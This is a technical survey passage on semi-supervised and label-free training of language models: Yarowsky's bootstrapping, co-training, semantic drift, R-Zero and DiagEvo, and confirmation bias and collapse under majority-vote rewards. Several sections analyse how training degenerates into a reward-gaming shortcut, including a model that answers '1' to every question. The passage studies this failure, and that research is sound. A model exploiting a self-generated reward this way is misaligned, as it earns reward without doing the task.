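Pan and colleagues saw Blum and Mitchell's constant labelling in practice when they combined TTRL with an existing method for training a model to verify and revise its answers, without balancing positive and negative verifier examples. The verifier ended up rejecting nearly every solution, right or wrong, and the model's accuracy collapsed. CoVerRL avoided this, and Pan and colleagues credit its equal numbers of positive and negative examples and its use of GRPO. Equal numbers prevent a constant verdict from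 earning more than half of the reward, and so play a similar role to the equal class weights in Blum and Mitchell's proof.

Even the trained verifier accepted about half of the wrong majority answers, and about 60% of them on questions where more than a fifth of the rollouts agreed. If it missed errors at random, a question it wrongly kept once would probably be removed the next time, but if it keeps missing the same errors, they stay in training because both the vote and the verifier accept them. Checks by programs or proof checkers are attractive because they don't share the model's misconceptions.

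## Yarowsky's algorithm and growth from confident seeds

Co-training needs two descriptions of every example, but Yarowsky's older algorithm needs only one classifier and a few reliable labels. It adds more labels by starting with the examples it is surest about. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used it to identify the senses of ambiguous words, and it nearly matched training on hand-labelled text. Similar methods did less well on other language tasks, where a few early mistakes led to more of the same kind. Some recent language models write their own practice questions and grow their training data in much the same way, and their labels also tend to get worse from round to round.

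### From two words to 7,538 examples

The word "plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 unlabelled examples of it in context and proceeded like this:

1. Choose a seed word for each sense. With "life" for the living thing and "manufacturing" for the factory, 82 examples get the first label and 106 the second. The other 98% stay unlabelled.
2. Learn rules from the labelled examples, each linking a nearby word to a sense. Rank them by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses when that word is present. In the first round, "animal" scored 6.27 for the living sense and "equipment" 4.70 for the factory.
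3. Apply the ranked list to every example, using only the highest-ranked rule that matches.
4. Label the examples whose probability is above a threshold, and leave the rest unlabelled.
5. Learn a new list from everything that now has a label, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Using a single rule in step 3 avoids counting the same evidence several times, since words like "animal" and "species" often appear together.

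An example can also lose its label if the label's probability falls below the threshold, so a misleading seed word can lose its influence as the algorithm finds better clues. In the final list for "plant", the seed words are no longer at the top, and "plant growth", "car" and "union" rank among the best clues. Yarowsky warns that some strong but wrong clues can still become entrenched. To dislodge them, he widened the window of nearby words during training and randomly varied the threshold.

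### One sense per document

The algorithm relies on two regularities of language. The first, one sense per collocation, is that a word nearly always has the same sense when it appears with the same neighbouring word. For adjacent content words, this holds more than 97% of the time. The second, one sense per discourse, is that a word nearly always keeps the same sense throughout a document. In Yarowsky's 37,232 hand-labelled examples, a word that occurred more than once in a document had the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. This regularity could help with only about half of the examples, because the rest had no other occurrence of the word in the same document.

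The second regularity lets the algorithm label an example that contains no known clue. If two mentions of "plant" in a document already have the living label, a third mention next to "cells" gets it too, and "cells" then becomes a clue for other documents. The algorithm can also use this regularity to correct mistakes. In one document, it changed the label on a sentence about "plant parts" from factory to living because three other mentions had the living label. When a document's labels were badly split between the two senses, Yarowsky removed them all.

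These are the accuracies in per cent for "plant", for "sake" (benefit or drink) and on average over twelve words:

| Method | Twelve words | "plant" | "sake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common sense | 63.9 | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Two seed words | 90.6 | 97.1 | 59.6 |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Seeds chosen quickly by hand | 95.5 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| Dictionary seeds and one sense per discourse | 96.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
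| Supervised training | 96.1 | 97.7 | 96.3 |

The supervised classifier did not use the document constraint, so the fairest comparison is 95.5% against 96.1%. Adding the constraint to the dictionary seeds reduced the error rate from 5.2% to 3.5%. The result for "sake" shows how much the algorithm depends on its seeds. With two poor seed words, it did far worse than always guessing the more common sense, and relabelling in each round did not fix this.

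### What the proofs minimise

Yarowsky gave no proof that the loop works. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, looked for a quantity that it reduces in every round. Let πₓ(j) be the probability that the classifier gives to label j for example x. Let φₓ(j) describe the current labelling, with all its weight on one label if x has a label and equal weight on all L labels if it doesn't. The objective is

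H = −Σₓ Σⱼ φₓ(j) log πₓ(j).

With two senses, an unlabelled example adds 0.69 to H when the classifier is undecided between them. If the classifier then raises the probability of the living sense to 90% and the example gets that label, the example adds 0.11.

Abney makes two changes to the algorithm and proves that H then falls in every round until it reaches a point where its slope is zero. First, a labeled example must stay labeled, although its label may change. Second, the threshold drops to 1/L, so an example gets a label if the classifier has any preference among the labels. In each round, training brings the classifier closer to the current labels, and giving each example its most probable label then minimizes H for that classifier.

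The proof also requires a learner that fits the current labels better in each round. Abney could not show this for Yarowsky's way of scoring rules, but proved it for a rather different one. For closer variants, he argued that a second objective, K, falls instead. K adds up the mismatch between each example's label and each of its clues separately, and is an upper bound on H.

Haffari and Sarkar (2007), in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm*, found an error in that second argument. Suppose three clues give the living sense 99%, 20% and 20%. The variant averages them to 46% and chooses "factory". But K is smaller for "living", because the first clue gives "factory" only 1%, which the logarithm penalizes heavily. Haffari and Sarkar repaired the result by measuring the mismatch with squared differences instead of logarithms, and proved that the variant reduces this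 new objective.

The true labels enter these objectives only through the seeds. If the classifier gives the living sense a probability of 99% in a sentence about a factory, the wrong label adds 0.01 to H, while the right one would add 4.6. Keeping the mistake therefore gives a lower H, and H could approach zero with a large share of the labels wrong. A falling objective shows only that the classifier and its labels increasingly agree. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025, the vote share rose while accuracy fell to zero.

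Haffari and Sarkar also picture the data as a network in which lines connect each example to its clues. In one version of the algorithm, each clue takes the majority label of its examples, each example takes the majority label of its clues, and this repeats until nothing changes. They prove that this version always stops, at a labelling where changing any one label would not reduce the number of lines between differently labelled points. The accuracy of that labelling depends on whether examples that share clues have the same true label, which is the cluster assumption again.

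Whitney and Sarkar (2012), in *Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation*, compared such variants with the original on four tasks. In sorting names into people, places and organisations, Yarowsky's algorithm scored 81.2% and the four network versions scored between 45.8% and 82.0%. A "cautious" version, which starts with at most five rules per label and allows five more in each round, scored 91.1%. Caution also raised accuracy from 62.9% to 78.6% on the two senses of "sentence", but it made little difference on the other two tasks.

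Whitney and Sarkar built a method to minimize one of these objectives directly. Adding caution raised its accuracy on names from 80.4% to 90.2%, even though the objective fell steadily without caution and no longer clearly fell with it. On this task, caution therefore mattered more than reducing the objective. For the word "land", most of the algorithms gave every example the same sense, which is one of the trivial solutions that Blum and Mitchell had described for co-training.

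### Drift

Growth from seeds often stalls on larger tasks. Pierce and Cardie's *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets* (2001) used co-training to find simple noun phrases in text. Co-training closed 36% of the error gap between their starting point and full supervision. After that, the declining quality of the automatic labels prevented further progress, and they proposed having a person correct the labels during co-training.

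Programs that collect lists of words have a similar problem, which researchers call semantic drift. For example, a program starts with a few female first names, finds phrases in which they occur, and uses those phrases to find more names. Once "Rose" and "Iris" are on the list, some of the phrases that contain them are about flowers. These phrases bring in "tulip", which brings in more phrases about flowers, and the list gradually shifts from names to flowers. Each new word is reasonable given the list at that moment, so checking the program's confidence may reveal nothing unusual.

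*Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) describes a remedy for drift that Curran and colleagues had designed. The program collects several lists at once, assuming that no word belongs to more than one. If it is collecting names and flowers, a phrase that attracts words from both lists is suspect, and the program can detect this without gold labels. The assumption isn't strictly true, since "Rose" is both a name and a flower, and the method doesn't protect against drift into a category that has no list.

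The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read the web continuously, used many constraints of this kind. For example, an athlete must be a person and cannot be a sport. Carlson and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report that after 67 days with little supervision, NELL had collected more than 242,000 beliefs with an estimated precision of 74%, so about 63,000 of them were presumably false.

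Some results were more encouraging. In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie (2003) found that self-training beat co-training on a task whose features had no natural division into two views. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) improved a strong parser, a model that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, by training it on its own analyses of unlabelled newspaper text. The parser proposed several analyses of each sentence, and a second model, the reranker, chose among them. They credited the reranker with making self-training work. The reranker had learned from hand-labelled sentences and used features that the parser did not, so its choices added information that the parser lacked.

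### Models that write their own questions

In label-free reinforcement learning, the pretrained model takes the place of the seed words, and the vote share takes the place of the probability that Yarowsky compared with his threshold. A fixed set of questions limits how far the training data can grow. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed this limit by having a model write the questions too. They start with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. One round goes like this:

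1. The Challenger trains to write questions that divide the Solver. If a share p of ten Solver answers matches the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble each other. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, and eight earn 0.4.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each of them ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
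3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions with the majority-vote reward, and the next round starts from the updated models.

Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by comparing them with answers from stronger models, once with GPT-4o and once with Gemini. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles. The table gives results in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training:

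| Round | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) | Benchmark average | Labels right, one model | Benchmark average, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

The two judges give different levels, and either could be wrong on hard or badly worded questions, but both show a steep fall. About 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained by the third round came in the first, when the labels were best. Still, the peak is high for a method that starts without any questions or answers. Training the same model on human-labelled problems gave an average, computed from the published scores, of 50.6%.

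Label quality declined partly because the questions got harder, as intended. The Solver from the end of round one scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those of round three. The filter accepted the same range of vote shares in every round, but the proportion of accepted labels that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63%, so a given vote share became a weaker sign of a correct answer. A fixed threshold like Yarowsky's works only if a given score means roughly the same thing throughout training.

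R-Zero also selects its examples differently from Yarowsky's algorithm, which labels the clearest cases first and keeps them to help label the harder ones. R-Zero discards every question on which eight or more answers agree, although those labels are probably the most reliable, because GRPO learns little from near-unanimous answers. Each round uses newly written questions, so the better labels from the first round don't stay in the training set to correct later ones. People wrote Yarowsky's sentences, but R-Zero's questions come from the Challenger, which can write one that has no correct answer. The filter's lower limit on agreement removes some of these. Without the filter, the average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2% to 26.7%.

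The 2026 paper *Easy Samples Are All You Need* stays closer to Yarowsky's algorithm. It starts from a small labelled set and moves from easy questions to harder ones. In its comparisons, it trains on the 70% of pseudo-labelled questions with the lowest entropy. It reports that the labels became more accurate over three rounds, whereas R-Zero's became less accurate.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why R-Zero eventually declines. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse in the second round, when 53.4% of its labels were right, but the 4-billion-parameter model still improved in the third, when only 48.8% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces diversity or amplifies a model's biases. When one model played both Challenger and Solver, the labels were less accurate from the first round on, which they attribute to overconfidence.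 Two copies that start identical but train separately seem to keep some useful differences.

### Keeping a record of mistakes

In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to slow the decline with DiagEvo, a system that keeps R-Zero's basic loop but makes two main changes.

The first is a memory of mistakes. After each round, a separate language model compares a response that disagreed with the pseudo-label with one that agreed, and describes where their reasoning first differs. The memory groups similar descriptions and counts how often each recurs, and the Challenger writes new questions that target the common ones. In one example, the Solver found two solutions to log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 but didn't check that each was greater than 5, a condition that rules one of them out. DiagEvo recorded the missing check and wrote new questions that required it. Once the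 Solver's average vote share on such questions reached 70%, DiagEvo marked the mistake as mastered.

The second change is a stricter filter, which keeps a question only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. If six of the Solver's twelve answers agree, the filter drops the question when the runner-up has five votes but keeps it when the runner-up has at most three. R-Zero's filter treats these cases alike because it uses only the leading answer's share of the votes.

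Wei, Ding and colleagues measured label accuracy on 200 questions per round whose answers people had verified. Without the memory or the stricter filter, the accuracy of the Solver's majority answers fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five. On the same round-five questions, a Solver trained with the memory got 72%, and one trained with both changes got 75%. Since every Solver answered the same questions, the gain can't come from discarding hard ones. With Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero and 63.4% before training.

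With the memory, accuracy still declined, but later. DiagEvo's accuracy peaked in round five and fell to 71.4% by round seven, whereas a version without the memory peaked at 69.5% in round three. Wei, Ding and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to choose the best round of each run, so the decision of when to stop depended on labels.

The memory resembles Yarowsky's clues because one recorded mistake connects many questions. However, the system treats the majority answer as correct when deciding which of two responses contains the mistake. If the majority is wrong, the memory may record sound reasoning as an error. "Mastered" likewise means only that the Solver's answers agree. The separate model could bring in some outside knowledge, but replacing the 4-billion-parameter version with a 235-billion-parameter one added only about one point in mathematics.

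### What could take the place of a document

One sense per discourse was useful to Yarowsky because it is a fact about how people write, independent of his classifier's confidence. He had checked it on labelled text, and it connects examples whose local clues differ. A classifier that mislabels a word in one sentence often labels it correctly in the next, so the majority label in the document can correct the mistake. A counterpart in mathematics would have to be a known fact that connects the answers to many questions, and the model's mistakes would have to violate it.

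Relations between answers are one candidate, but a model that makes the same mistake consistently can still satisfy them. For example, if two numbers have no common factor greater than 1, multiplying their numbers of divisors gives the number of divisors of their product. Since 4 has three divisors and 15 has four, 60 has twelve. A model that counts repeated prime factors only once will answer two for 4, four for 15 and eight for 60, which satisfies the relation even though the answers for 4 and 60 are wrong.

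The fact that perfect squares always have an odd number of divisors does expose the mistake, because this model gives two for 4 and four for 36. A program could detect that both answers are wrong without any gold labels, and other answers that rely on the same rule, such as eight for 60, would then be suspect. But someone has to think of a constraint that the mistake violates. Mutual exclusion has the same limitation as a guard against semantic drift, since it helps only if the right rival category is on the list.

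Substituting an answer back into the question is simpler, where the question allows it. In another of DiagEvo's questions, the Solver accepted both 3 and −2 as solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Substituting −2 gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so −2 fails no matter how many rollouts agree on it. But this method checks one question at a time and doesn't spread a correct label to other questions.

Code can do both. A short program that counts divisors answers the question for every number at once, so the labels all depend on the same program being correct. A second program that tries every possible divisor can test the first on small numbers without relying on a rule about squares that could be wrong. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on coding tasks that the model sets itself and checks the answers by running the code in Python, so a common wrong answer gets no reward.

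Other systems bring in outside information at different points. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the question writer a few human examples. These should keep the questions sensible, but the model still produces the labels. *MM-Zero* (2026) has a model write code that draws the pictures for its visual questions. Working code guarantees a picture but not a correct answer to the question. The model's accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

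More reliable labels don't necessarily make a model better at mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 52.7% in mathematics with *Absolute Zero*'s method and 53.7% with R-Zero, whose labels were much less reliable. *Absolute Zero*'s method trains on code and R-Zero trains on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It does suggest that training on questions in the target subject can make up for many wrong labels. To combine mathematics questions with more reliable labels, a model would have to translate the questions into programs. Its misconceptions can again produce wrong labels at that step, because a program can run correctly and still answer a different question from the one intended.

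## Confirmation bias and collapse during training

A wrong pseudo-label does the most harm when the model that produced it trains on it and then produces the next label. The model becomes more confident in the mistake each time, which researchers call confirmation bias. In label-free reinforcement learning, this can end in collapse, when the self-generated reward stays high or keeps rising while true accuracy falls, as has happened in many long runs. The main theorem on the subject explains why a model becomes more confident in its answers, but not why its accuracy can then fall below where it started.

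### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* by training a network to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, with 4,000 labelled examples. The researchers used the network's own predicted probabilities as labels for the other photographs and updated them after every pass over the data. The network fitted these labels closely, including the mistakes, and misclassified 11.4% of held-out photographs.

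Arazo and colleagues' main remedy, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and blends the labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". This makes the network less confident, so it fits its wrong labels less closely. The error fell to 7.2%, and on a harder set with a hundred classes it fell from 48.5% to 41.8%. With only 500 labelled photographs in the ten-class set, mixup still left an error of 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contained only about one true label, so the researchers also set a minimum number of labelled images per batch.

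They had to guard against a second problem as well. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, a network tends to put every image into the same class. Arazo and colleagues borrowed a penalty against this from earlier work:

R = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / h_c),

where p_c is the expected share of class c and h_c is the average probability that the network gives it. With ten equally common classes, R is zero if the network uses them equally and about 3.9 if it puts 99.1% of the probability on one of them. It would be hard to add such a penalty to majority-vote training in mathematics, because nobody knows in advance how often each answer should come up.

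### Training on one question

He et al. proved that, under their assumptions, majority-vote training on a single question pushes the probability of the starting majority answer toward 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

They model each round of training as a trade-off between reward and change. The new model π maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_k),

where π_k is the current model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is a known result:

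π(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The rest follows in a few steps:

1. Rollouts with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by a factor of exp(1/β). The others have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. All the probabilities then shrink by a common factor so that they add up to 1.
2. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer. After the round it is p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).
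3. Dividing this by the probability of all other answers gives the new odds, p/(1 − p) · exp(1/β). Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β).
4. If the same answer keeps winning, its odds grow without limit and p approaches 1.

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round, so an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 goes to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. This process, called sharpening, moves probability toward answers the model already favours, whether or not they are correct.

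A real update covers only part of this distance. If it covers a fraction η, the remaining gap 1 − p is eventually multiplied by 1 − η(1 − exp(−1/β)) at each step. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the gap shrinks by about 6% per step, so p approaches the same limit more slowly. He et al. sketch a similar argument for most certainty rewards. They used no KL penalty in their default runs, so β is best read as describing how far one round moves the model.

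### What the theorem assumes

This derivation measures each round's change from the model produced by the previous round, while the usual penalty measures it from a fixed reference copy. With a fixed copy and an unchanging majority answer, every round would have the same solution, and the answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 0.64. The difference hardly matters at the settings researchers use, because with β = 0.04 a single round already multiplies the answer's odds by about 70 billion.

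The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues tested this on four questions from MATH-500, training a model on each one separately for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. The most common answers began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. Their shares rose in each of the first ten steps and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%, and no other answer won a vote.

The assumption is less safe with the eight rollouts per question of their default runs. Suppose an answer has a probability of 60% and loses the vote once by bad luck. A full round with β = 1 then divides its odds by 2.72, which lowers its probability to 36% and makes its rival the modal answer. With smaller steps, one unlucky vote matters less, so the early favourite will usually, but not always, survive.

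The least realistic assumption is that questions don't affect each other. If each question converged separately to its starting majority answer, average accuracy would move to the starting majority accuracy and stay there. It would usually rise, since majority voting is usually more accurate than a single response, and it would never collapse. But Zuo and colleagues' models ended above their starting majority accuracy, while accuracy in longer runs on large sets has fallen far below its starting level.

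He and colleagues also directly observed that training on one question can change a model's answers to others. They trained a model on single questions for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other questions changed from wrong to right. The theorem is therefore good evidence about sharpening on one question, but the collapse of a whole model has to come from what the questions share.

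### Single questions in practice

To see how often training corrects an answer, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 questions, 100 times over. The reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens, not a vote. They then checked the model's greedy answer, which comes from always choosing the most probable next token.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong.

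### Rise and fall on 17,000 problems

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. They used eight rollouts per question and 64 questions per step, and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority-vote training matched or slightly outperformed gold-label training. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

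They varied four settings, one at a time, to see whether better tuning would prevent this:

- With 16 rollouts per question the model collapsed within 220 steps, and with 32 within 180. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass over the data, which takes about 270 steps.
- Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used rollouts and rewards from an outdated model.
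- A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.
- A higher sampling temperature, which makes the rollouts more varied, kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak.

The result for rollouts is surprising because a larger vote more reliably identifies the model's modal answer. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also pushes the model more strongly toward the majority answer. A more reliable vote lets the model sharpen faster, but this doesn't help on questions where its modal answer is wrong.

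Finally, they combined all the settings that had made training more stable and continued training. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes over the data. They conclude that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem.

### Different rewards, different failures

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data, tuning the settings for each one separately:

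| Reward | How it is computed | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Match with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token predictions from a uniform guess | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
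| Token-level entropy | Average negative entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003, so multiplying probabilities favours short responses. Averaging log-probabilities removes this preference but rewards padding. Suppose a solution of 50 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 150 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.13, although the solution is no better.

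The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it avoids both problems but doesn't directly limit what the rest of the response looks like. Self-certainty was the most robust of the five to changes in the settings, and a KL penalty kept it from collapsing, but it also improved the model less.

### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues saw a much more abrupt failure with the majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with 32 rollouts per question. Accuracy on held-out competitions peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached with gold labels. It then collapsed as the reward jumped and the model's distance from its starting version rose sharply.

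After 1,200 steps the model answered every question with 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it responded with only the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Other responses put different fragments around the 1, and the model's text had become close to random. In the runs of He and colleagues, by contrast, the text became more predictable as training went on. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable warning sign of collapse under a majority vote.

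A model that gives the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward, because its samples would always agree. Blum and Mitchell noted the equivalent in co-training, where two classifiers that assign the same label to every example agree perfectly. Only the pretrained model's existing tendencies keep majority-vote training away from this solution, and training changes those tendencies.

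### Why training can reach the constant answer

A simple calculation suggests how a constant answer can take over. Suppose a share s of the rollouts on some question skip the problem and just answer 1. Among the remaining rollouts, the most common answer has a share m. The shortcut wins the vote if s is greater than (1 − s)m, which means

s > m/(1 + m).

On an easy question with m = 90%, the shortcut needs more than 47% of the rollouts. That threshold falls to just over 14% when m = 16.6%, as at the start of Zuo and colleagues' training on AIME 2024, and to below 5% when m = 5%.

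Training suppresses the shortcut below the threshold, where it gets no reward, and reinforces it above the threshold. Answering "1" takes the same few tokens on every question, so rewarding the shortcut on one question makes it more common on all the others. The shortcut could therefore pass the threshold on the hardest questions first and then on easier ones. This would explain why collapse can come suddenly after hundreds of good steps, and why it comes sooner on harder data. Nobody seems to have measured how common such shortcuts are before a collapse, so this explanation remains tentative.

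A classifier trained on fixed inputs is less prone to collapsing to a constant prediction. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, a constant prediction contradicts most of the true labels. At first it also contradicts most of the stored pseudo-labels, because the images have ten different labels between them. In majority-vote training, by contrast, the label itself changes to 1 as soon as the shortcut answer wins the vote.

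Unlike a classifier, a language model writes the reasoning that its final answer depends on, so it can make its answers identical by no longer writing anything about the question. This differs only in degree from how a classifier can collapse, since Arazo and colleagues needed a penalty to keep their classifier from putting every input into one class.

### Rewards for confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tried to measure the feedback between a model's confidence and its rewards. Let rᵢ be the reward that rollout i receives, rᵢ* the reward that the gold label would give, and r̃ᵢ the reward that the model would give using only its own rollouts. For a group of G rollouts, they define three measures:

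- **Noise** is the average error of the rewards, (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|.
- **Coupling** is 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|. It equals 1 if the rewards depend only on the model itself, as they do in plain majority voting.
- **Skew** compares two kinds of error. It is the amount of under-reward divided by the amount of over-reward, minus the ratio that would result if errors hit right and wrong rollouts equally often.

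Take two questions with ten rollouts each. On the first, nine rollouts are right and win the vote. On the second, six rollouts share a wrong answer, two are right, and two give other wrong answers. Eight of the 20 rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.4. Six of these errors reward a wrong answer and two penalise a right one, a ratio of 0.33. Since 11 of the 20 rollouts are right, evenly spread errors would give a ratio of 11/9, or 1.22. The skew is −0.89, and a negative value means too much reward for wrong answers. (It appears only when several questions are pooled. For a single question with a wrong majority, this measure can't be negative.)

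To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic with known answers and corrupted the gold rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it makes wrong answers more probable rather than just weakening the updates toward right ones. Coupling strengthened the updates in both directions, so it helped on questions where the majority answer was right and hurt on the others.

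They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems. These are the results in per cent over six benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Vote share as the reward | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER (two models) | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Gold labels | 38.9 | 55.5 |

All four label-free methods raised average accuracy but lowered pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct. Sharpening should have this effect, because it removes rare correct answers along with rare wrong ones. Training with gold labels left pass@8 almost unchanged.

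The vote-share reward for a rollout is the share of rollouts that agree with it. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is less noisy than a 0-or-1 vote when the majority is wrong and the right answer comes second. Training with it still went much worse than training with the 0-or-1 vote, so a less noisy reward on such questions doesn't ensure better training.

Their own method, RLER, trains two versions of the model on different parts of the data. Each generates eight rollouts, and all 16 go into a shared vote. The reward blends the 0-or-1 vote with the vote share, giving the 0-or-1 vote more weight when the two versions are confident in the same answer. When they are less confident, fewer rollouts with the majority answer enter the update. At the end, the researchers merge the two versions into one model. Removing the second version hurt the results more than removing any other part.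 RLER also improved smoothly as the training data grew from 8,000 to about a million samples, while the single-model baseline was less stable.

### Shared bugs in code

Running code can provide outside information, but only if the expected output comes from somewhere other than the model. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses a reward for when the expected outputs are unknown. The model writes several programs for the same task, and each one runs on a set of generated inputs. A program's reward is the share of inputs on which its output matches the most common output among the programs.

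A program that counts divisors but overlooks repeated prime factors is right for 6, 10, 15 and 30 but wrong for 12. If these are the five test inputs and correct programs win the vote on 12, the flawed program still gets a reward of 0.8. If most programs share the bug, the flawed program gets 1.0 and the correct programs get 0.8. The paper acknowledges that programs can share bugs and that test inputs can miss the critical case.

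Having a model review its own code doesn't necessarily help. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) starts from the earlier finding that language models give higher scores to text in their own style, whatever its quality. The paper argues that as repeated self-training narrows the model's style, its preferences as a reviewer narrow in the same way, and it accepts worse code with more confidence. This is a form of confirmation bias that arises through the model's reviews instead of its votes. The argument depends on the writer and the reviewer changing together, so it wouldn't apply to a reviewer outside the training loop.

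### Confidence without a vote

Training on one's own output doesn't have to increase confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model trains on unfiltered samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

When a model trains on its own samples, each sample pulls the model toward itself, and on average these pulls cancel. Majority voting counts only the rollouts with the majority answer, so the pulls no longer cancel. They add up to the gradient of that answer's total probability, and following it makes the model's answers agree more. The sharpening in majority-vote training therefore comes from selecting samples, not from self-training itself.

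Sumit and colleagues tested the neutral case with ordinary fine-tuning. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on all of its answers, for five rounds. They measured its accuracy and confidence on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, after correcting for its initial overconfidence. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence ended about five points too high. On the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, which matters for any method that relies on the most confident answers first.

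They traced the sharpening to two common practices. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it toward that answer, and sampling excluded improbable tokens. Together these reduced the entropy of the model's output by 60% over four rounds. With one pass over each answer and no tokens excluded, the entropy barely changed, from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 in the last, although they ran this version only once.

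In another single run, the model trained only on the half of its answers it was most confident about, which is closer to voting. It ended about 4.6 points overconfident, while models that trained on a random half stayed almost exactly calibrated. Rescaling the model's confidence can correct its average confidence without labels, but generally can't fix how its answers rank by confidence, so the confident mistakes stay near the top.

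### Collapse as a test of the model

He et al. propose using collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and suggest that models that take longer to collapse will gain more. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the gold ones. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later improved more on AIME 2024 when trained with gold labels. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common alternative.

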